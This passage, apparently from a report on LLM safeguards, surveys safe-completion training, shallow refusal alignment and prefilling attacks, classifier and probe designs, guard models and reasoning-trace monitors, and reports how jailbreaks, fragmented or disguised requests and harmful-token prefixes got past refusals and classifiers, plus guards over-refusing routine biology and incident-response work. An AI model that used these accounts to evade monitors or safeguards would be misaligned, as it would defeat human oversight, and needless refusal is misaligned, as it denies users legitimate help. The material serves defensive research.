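| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly general, with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
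| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If OpenAI had added the two scores instead, the full instructions would have scored 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which is almost the same. Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously harmful reply scores zero however helpful it is. Multiplying them also encourages the partial answers that the decision rule in the previous section often favours.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic to compare two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones, but slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher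 on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

The version trained on safe completions also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, on a scale from 1 to 4. Better-explained refusals could account for most of the rise, because a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education or risk context scores 2.

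GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

Models graded all of these tests, so OpenAI also had people compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. This is the best evidence for the method because it isolates the change in training and doesn't depend on OpenAI's own rules.

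The reward scores replies one at a time, so it misses the risk that someone could collect several acceptable partial answers and combine them into something harmful. While some later work has moved away from refusals, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the line between requests a model answers and requests it refuses, and focuses on making the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

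Qi and colleagues called safety alignment shallow if training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. Under deep safety alignment, the model can return to a refusal even after it has started to give a harmful reply.

The safety-trained Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also tested the version without safety training. When they started each of its replies with a short refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Even this version tended to continue a refusal once it was started, because refusals in ordinary text rarely turn into compliance. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making the model begin its reply with a refusal.

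To find out whether it had done so, they compared each safety-trained model with its base model, the version from before safety training, one token at a time. The comparison used a set of harmful instructions with a harmful answer to each:

1. Give both models the same instruction and the same opening part of the harmful answer.
2. Record the probability that each model assigns to every possible next token.
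3. Calculate how much the two sets of probabilities differ.
4. Add the next token of the harmful answer and repeat.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p_trained(v) × log(p_trained(v) / p_base(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the two models give every token the same probability, D is 0. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, D is about 1.54. Later in the answer, if the trained model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the base model gives each 50%, D is only 0.005.

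For both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as the base model would have.

A test based only on complete replies can miss that training has made only the first token of a harmful reply less likely. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the product is 0.0009 and the model looks very safe. But if anything gets the reply past its first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.9.

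Qi and colleagues found that when a reply already contained five harmful tokens, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 harmful tokens, the rate was 57.0%. This weakness is particularly relevant to open-weight models because the person running the model also controls how it generates text.

### Why training stays near the surface

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

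*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added an explanation based on how models learn. A language model tends to continue whatever it has started. After the first words of a refusal, even the base model can predict the rest fairly well, so the model learns little from the later tokens. The error that drives learning is 95% when the model gives the correct next token a probability of 5%, but only 1% when that probability is already 99%.

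They also proved a limit on this effect. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, its next-token probabilities can change only slowly as training adjusts the weights, at a rate below C × √(2ε), where C is a constant. With ε at 0.01, this limit is about 0.14 × C. But in their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5, where the limit is C and therefore no real restriction. The measurements support the general mechanism, but the theorem does not show how strong it is in practice.

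*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also found that the learning signal is concentrated in the early tokens. It attributes this to the structure of the training loss, in which early tokens have shorter chains of dependence. Under either explanation, adding more ordinary refusals to the training data is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Training the model to recover

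The remedy that Qi and colleagues tested is to train on replies that begin badly and then turn into refusals. The loss is

a × [−log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of a harmful reply)] + (1 − a) × [−log p(good reply | harmless request)]

The vertical bar means "given". The first bracket is small when the model is likely to refuse even though its reply already contains k harmful tokens. Those tokens are only part of the context, so training does not reward the model for writing them. The second bracket is small when the model still gives a good reply to a harmless request. Including this bracket stops the model from learning to refuse everything. The weight a balances the two aims, and Qi and colleagues set it to 0.2.

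The researchers chose k, the number of tokens of a harmful answer placed before the refusal, separately for each example. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, so the model had to learn to recover after harmful openings of many different lengths. When k is above 0, the training text is strange because a harmful answer breaks off mid-sentence and a refusal follows, so neither human writers nor the model would normally produce it.

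The experiment used only 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful reply and a refusal. For the harmless requests, the "good replies" were those that the original model had given, so that its normal behaviour would change as little as possible. Qi and colleagues started from the safety-trained Llama-2-7B, because they did not have Meta's original training process. These were the rates of harmful replies before and after:

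| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already contains 10 harmful tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Reply already contains 20 harmful tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Reply already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised jailbreaks, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automatically optimised jailbreaks, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
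| Varied sampling of replies, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling of replies, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The KL divergence on later tokens also rose, which confirms that the training affected later parts of the reply. The training slightly reduced the model's general usefulness, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The model improved most on the kind of failure it had been trained to avoid. Optimised jailbreaks still worked on almost a fifth of requests, so shallow alignment was only part of the reason they work. Further training on harmful examples could also remove the refusals, although the version with deeper alignment was sometimes more resistant.

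### What later work has changed

Later studies have mostly confirmed that ordinary safety training is shallow. *SafeThinker* (2026) tested an earlier defence, SafeDecoding, on Llama-3 and found that it failed more than 80% of the time when a reply began with 20 harmful tokens. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which covers building safety into a model's initial training, reviews the evidence and describes deep alignment as an unsolved problem.

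Kumar and colleagues made preference training more effective by training in three stages, from easy pairs of replies to hard ones. They measured difficulty by whether the model's own reply before this training was closer to the safe or the unsafe reply, and they updated the frozen reference copy of the model after each stage. The average rate of harmful replies fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9%, and the success rate of five types of attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The models still refused almost none of the harmless requests in XSTest.

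Kumar and colleagues also measured how much less likely training made each token of an unsafe reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, standard DPO made a typical token about 27 times less likely, and the staged method made it about 8,000 times less likely. So even standard DPO had some effect deep into the reply, at least on unsafe replies similar to those in its training data. This qualifies the 2024 finding, which came from models whose developers had trained them in other ways. Even so, when a reply began with harmful tokens, the staged method failed in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 60% for standard DPO.

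Lyu and colleagues questioned whether depth is the right goal. A reply can turn harmful at any point, even after a long and proper refusal, and the model then tends to continue the harmful text. They concluded that training should teach a model to recover from a harmful passage wherever it occurs. Their first version of this training uses the harmful passages that the current model handles worst. It made models better at recovering mid-reply and performed about as well as other methods against several common jailbreaks.

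Shallow training may also produce models that detect harm in their replies but don't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply gets longer. The difference is easiest to detect if a program inserts, partway through the reply, the marker that normally opens the model's turn.

Another approach is to have the model assess a request before it commits to an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment, then a decision, then a reply. The changes from training were spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first tokens. According to the paper, this removes the single weak point that shallow alignment creates, but its results only partly support that claim. Overwriting the decision still changed the safety of the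 reply to match, although training had also made the reply more resistant.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, while the leading open-weight models are more than a hundred times larger. Kumar and colleagues found that the advantage of their method grew as model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but they did only one training run at each size.

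### Refusals in Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how little refusal training can do in a leading open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. UK AISI and CAISI first published this result on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

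Kimi K3 was capable enough for this to matter. In AISI's 32-step network simulation, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the simulation had no active defenders. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so in about 20. The institutes had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so these results do not show which models refuse more.

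Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 trained with much more computing power in the later stages, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, found in November that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after they bypassed its safeguards.

In results published in December 2026, AISI reported that the model also did not refuse any of the simulated attacks when it worked as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal. On three new simulations, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026, though neither model completed the hardest one. Refusing every such task would also be a mistake, because an authorised security tester might ask for the same work.

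## Classifiers on requests and replies

A company that hosts a model can use a classifier to screen out harmful requests and replies that refusal training misses. A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to break a rule. Most current classifiers are themselves language models, usually much smaller than the model they protect.

### From text to action

A classifier turns a text into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the host compares the score with a threshold. Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, does this in a particularly simple way. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained it to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. The score depends on the values z_yes and z_no that the model calculates for the two possible answers:

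s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0, s is 0.88. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the text. If the host raised the threshold to 0.9, the same text would pass.

The host also chooses what happens after a flag. Anthropic by default sends requests flagged on Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology requests go to Opus 5, requests for cyberattack techniques go to Opus 4.8, and a notice tells the user about the switch. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses so they can edit the message and try again. The classifiers can also stop a reply partway through. They check files and search results as well as messages, so text the user did not write can trigger a block.

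Another option is to let the reply through and review it afterwards. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower classifier in the background so that users don't have to wait but the company can still intervene, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

A host may choose a strict threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes setting the threshold so that the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the threshold then usually reaches only low-risk material. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

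Despite the margin, Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. It still retrained the classifier, which now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

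### Training data from a written list

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and real examples of people seeking help with chemical weapons are scarce. Anthropic solved this for its Constitutional Classifiers by generating examples from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives some entries from a list about chemical weapons. Forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed entries, the classifier would be more likely to flag chemistry in general.

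The method has six steps:

1. Have a language model without safety training write requests that cover the items on the list.
2. Have it write both harmful and harmless replies, and discard any accidental refusals.
3. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. Have a model invent further attacks, and add those.
5. Add a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
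6. Fine-tune a language model to predict the labels.

The output classifier learns to predict, after every token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. The host can therefore stop a reply as soon as the score passes the threshold.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past an early version of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably extracts detailed answers to most harmful questions in a subject. A later version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic later reported that one participant in a bug bounty programme had found a universal jailbreak.

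The developer can revise the written list and retrain the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote its biology list to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but did not publish a miss rate.

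In July 2026, Anthropic published the list behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which has four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
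| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

The list describes what Anthropic intends, and the classifiers don't always achieve it. Log analysis and incident response are benign on this list, but commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's responders with this work that same month. The boundary also depends on other companies' models. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if no widely available model can find it and as low-risk if others can, so each stronger open-weight release should move some requests from high-risk to low-risk.

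### Why rare misuse calls for two stages

An earlier example showed that most flags are false alarms when misuse is rare. This is true even of a much more accurate classifier. Suppose a service receives a million requests, ten of them malicious, and its classifier flags 90% of the malicious requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones. A second, more careful classifier then checks every flagged request and keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false alarms.

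| | Malicious requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 9 | About 500 |
| Still flagged after the second | About 8 | About 5 |

Adding a second classifier raises the share of correct flags from less than 2% to about 62%. The service misses one more malicious request but raises about 495 fewer false alarms. The second classifier can use a lot of compute per request because it processes only about 509 requests out of a million.

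After the first flag, the probability of malice is about 1.8%. Under the decision rule for refusals, that is high enough to refuse immediately if the potential harm is 100 times the benefit. If the harm is only 10 times the benefit, the threshold is about 9%, so it is better to wait for the second classifier.

The example assumes that the second classifier can recognise the first one's mistakes. If both classifiers react to the same misleading feature, such as the name of a disease, the second will confirm far more than 1% of the false alarms.

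Data from social media show how much the share of harmful material affects the reliability of flags. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave four general-purpose models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and asked them to judge posts that people had also labelled. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% were unsafe, and 87% to 88% of the models' flags were correct. Among random posts, 2.7% were unsafe, and only 31% to 55% of the flags were correct. The two sets of posts also differed in content, so the rarity of unsafe posts may not explain the whole drop. Even in the random posts, harmful material was 2,700 times as common as in the example above.

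### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a redesign of Anthropic's system after further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers hid a harmful request in scattered pieces that looked harmless separately. Others got the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the request. Both methods worked because separate classifiers checked the request and the reply, without comparing them. Attacks of this sort also made the model less capable, and two of them lowered its score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.

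The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the request and then, as the model writes its reply, keeps scoring the two together. To compare the designs, Anthropic paid red-teamers to find methods of getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

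To reduce the cost, Anthropic screened every exchange with a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, and passed about 10% of exchanges to the larger one. That costs about 43% as much as running the larger model on everything (a third plus a tenth). Newer underlying models and more efficient software provided the rest of the saving, and the total cost fell by a factor of 5.4.

The last step was to replace the small model with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers calculates a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

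p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are activations, the w's and b are learned numbers, and σ does the conversion. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

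Two changes to the training made the probe much better. First, Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger a flag. Second, it gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful and a harmless reply share the same innocuous opening, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%, because half of the examples that contain it are labelled "harmful". With the new weighting, the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange brought a large penalty.

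On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, though. The probe and the Haiku classifier also tended to make different mistakes, as the second stage in the earlier example requires. The final system therefore uses both. The probe screens everything, and when its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

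z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

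The roughly 40-fold cost reduction that Anthropic advertises is relative to the exchange classifier; the reduction from the old design is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but it later measured the old design at only 0.073%. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one, which improved on them mainly by using less compute.

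Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but there are too few discoveries to rank the designs reliably. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also tested the designs on different Claude models and changed the questions and rewards between some tests. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small and a large classifier, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

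Google uses a similar approach to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and has a language model judge the rest. One version made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

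Kramár and colleagues found that probes that average over every token work poorly on long texts. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 100 consecutive tokens are harmful and score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks harmless. Google instead averaged over short stretches, such as ten tokens, and used the highest result, which here would be 5. Probes of this general kind now protect Gemini, but the researchers found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

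All of these measurements come from closed models that their developers host. A company that hosts an open-weight model could train its own probe, since it has access to the activations, but the Claude and Gemini results don't show how well that probe would work.

### Two designs for open guard models

Hosts that cannot build their own classifier can download a guard model, a separate model that labels requests or replies as allowed or not. Older guards learn a fixed set of categories from labelled examples and never receive the policy, which makes them hard to adapt. Majumdar and colleagues found that Meta's Llama Guard did far worse on random Bluesky posts than the general-purpose model it was built from, and giving it the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap.

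Newer guards take the policy as an input, so a host can change the rules without retraining the guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, takes a written policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. Developers can read the reasoning to see why the model flagged a text. They can also use policies others have written, such as the set for protecting teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

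Shieldstral has only 3 billion parameters and, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), needs one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The host supplies general instructions, one yes-or-no question and the text, and gets back a single score with no reasoning to explain it. The host can choose its own threshold for the score or use it to rank texts for review.

Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples. To make it pay attention to the question, they paired the same text with different questions. A text that encourages arson, for example, should get a "yes" when the question is about violence and a "no" when it is about a closely related category that the text does not violate. Adding generated examples of this kind raised the F1 score on unfamiliar policies from 61.1% to 84.4%. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flags that are correct,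 with recall (R), the share of harmful items flagged:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard both averaged 84.9% on standard text tests. On the unfamiliar policies, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and the finished Shieldstral scored 91.3%. Mistral's researchers attribute this gap partly to gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, which also makes that model much slower.

OpenAI's own test, reported in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), was harder. It gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. For example, a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right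 only 47% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also acknowledges that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. For its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out text on sensitive subjects and sends only that text to a reasoning model. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

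### Six guards on biology tasks

Good scores on general tests do not guarantee good results in a specialised field. Days after Shieldstral came out, the biology software company LatchBio tested six open guards on 33 red-team tasks with hidden dangers, such as genetic sequences from disguised pathogens, and 40 routine research tasks. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* gives both error rates for four of them:

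| Guard | Red-team tasks flagged | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral (strictest threshold tested) | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

The other two, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, refused 14 and 11 of the 40 routine tasks. The model gpt-oss-safeguard classified 37 of the 73 tasks correctly, fewer than the 40 that a guard accepting everything would have got right.

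Changing the threshold could not fix Shieldstral's performance. Its average score was 0.005 for the dangerous tasks and 0.072 for the routine ones. A randomly chosen dangerous task would score higher than a randomly chosen routine one only 41% of the time. LatchBio concludes that the scores are in the wrong order, but with so few tasks, 41% is not clearly different from the 50% expected by chance. A safer conclusion is that the scores carry almost no information about these tasks.

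The guards seem to have reacted to names, much as keyword rules do. Five of the six refused a task about a gene drive to control malaria, and four refused one about an Ebola diagnostic test. The categories they assigned were often wrong as well. Llama Guard applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to routine work and 3 times to real threats. It flagged most of the threats it caught as "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or data files.

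The reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard was relevant but unreliable. It usually covered dual use and the policy, but concluded in 84% of red-team trials that the request was harmless. In the malaria case, the model correctly classified the work as defensive but refused because the policy allowed such work only if it gave no meaningful help towards a weapon. LatchBio's policy may therefore be partly responsible for some of the wrong refusals.

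The test has other limitations. LatchBio gave its biosecurity policy only to Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, because the other four guards use their own categories. It also pasted long data files into the requests, which made WildGuard produce meaningless repetition instead of a verdict. Shieldstral's model card, as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, lists disguised text and very long documents as weaknesses. LatchBio also reports Nemotron's overall accuracy as roughly 28%, but the rates in its table imply about 52%.

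LatchBio tested the guards only on requests. A task that hides its purpose may be easier to recognise once a model has started to answer it, and an exchange classifier uses the reply as well as the request.

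## Monitoring the model while it reasons and writes

Many open-weight models now write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a classifier that checks only the request and the final answer misses it. A reasoning monitor checks the trace or the answer as the model writes it, and can intervene before the reply is complete. Like other serving-layer safeguards, the monitor is not included with the downloaded model.

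### Harmful reasoning before a safe answer

A model can refuse a request after working out the harmful details. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, the open-weight Qwen3-8B received a request about evading drug detection. It outlined detailed strategies in its reasoning trace and then refused in its answer. A copy of the model with its refusals removed gave harmful details in both the trace and the answer.

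Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, attribute this mismatch to training, which mostly rewards accurate and safe final answers and leaves the model free to explore in its trace. The trace still matters for the answer, because the probability of a given answer depends on which traces the model is likely to write:

P(answer | request) = Σ P(answer | trace, request) × P(trace | request)

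The sum runs over all possible traces. Suppose a model writes a harmful trace for 10% of requests, and gives a harmful answer after 60% of those traces but after only 1% of safe ones. Overall, it gives harmful answers to 6.9% of requests. A monitor that stopped every harmful trace would reduce this to 0.9%, but it would also interrupt the 4% of requests where a harmful trace would have led to a safe answer.

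Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole reasoning trace, including any harmful information in it, even if the model refuses in its final answer. A company that hosts the model for others can hide the trace from them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show raw traces to users, because the traces can contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions to the model. OpenAI also warns that it does not hold these models' reasoning to the same safety standards as their final messages.

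### Comparing traces and answers in fifteen models

In *Chain of Risk* (May 2026), Li, Hou and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning trace is less safe than its answer. They gave fifteen reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from seven public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored every trace and answer on twenty safety principles, such as physical harm, privacy and cybersecurity. Scores ran from 1 (no meaningful concern) to 5 (a severe violation). In a check on 80 samples, the judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. However, both judges were among the fifteen models tested, so they also scored their own outputs.

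Traces were more severe than answers on average for every model, but the differences were tiny, from 0.0017 to 0.0278 points. One reason is that the average covers all twenty principles, most of which are irrelevant to any one prompt. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the largest gap, averaging 1.0465 for traces and 1.0187 for answers. This gap is equivalent to about half a point on a single principle per prompt.

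Severe failures are easier to interpret. Li, Hou and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if it scored at least 4 on any principle. They called an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer a "leak", and a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer an "escape". These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Average gap between trace and answer | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 0.0208 | 3.05% | 0.63% |
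| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0049 | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.0083 | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.0278 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0.0017 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0083 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0178 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0219 | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The average gap is a poor guide to severe failures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the second-largest gap but the fewest leaks, about 8 in 41,000 prompts. Escapes were more common than leaks in six of the fifteen models. In one escape, GLM-Z1-9B treated a request for recipes from a video game as harmless fiction, then gave instructions for real weapons in its answer. A host therefore needs to check both the trace and the answer.

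The risk was concentrated in misinformation, illegal activity, discrimination, and physical and psychological harm. The gap between the reasoning trace and the answer was clearest for illegal activity. The study is better evidence about these broad harms than about expert help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### A second model that reads the trace

The simplest monitor is a guard model that receives the request and the finished reasoning trace and labels the trace before the host releases the answer. Guards built to check answers label traces poorly. Li, Wang and colleagues tested six of them on 800 answers and 800 traces from closed reasoning models, and every guard did worse on the traces. On output from Grok 3, Llama Guard 4's F1 score fell from 44.7% on answers to 29.3% on traces.

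Reasoning traces are much longer than most answers, and models often change direction in them with words such as "wait" or "however". A guard can miss a harmful passage in the middle because the trace ends safely. *HarmThoughts* (2026) studies this mixture by labelling each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces, an average of about 56 sentences per trace. Each sentence may be harmful, neutral or an attempt by the model to stay safe.

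Li, Wang and colleagues trained two small guards, also called ReasoningShield, specifically for reasoning traces. Each guard identifies the type of risk in the request, analyses the trace step by step, combines the findings and gives a verdict of safe, potentially harmful or harmful. A host can decide whether to block potentially harmful traces. Three larger models did most of the labelling for the 7,000 training traces. The guards first learned from about 4,000 traces on which all three models agreed, then from about 3,000 harder ones through direct preference optimization.

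| Guard | F1 on traces from open models | F1 on traces from closed models | Memory (GB) | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 72.8% | 42.2% | 15.0 | 0.18 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 67.6% | 62.1% | 27.0 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with ReasoningShield's instructions | 89.0% | 82.5% | 135.4 | 55.08 |
| ReasoningShield (1B) | 89.4% | 77.7% | 2.3 | 4.63 |
| ReasoningShield (3B) | 91.8% | 81.4% | 6.0 | 5.77 |

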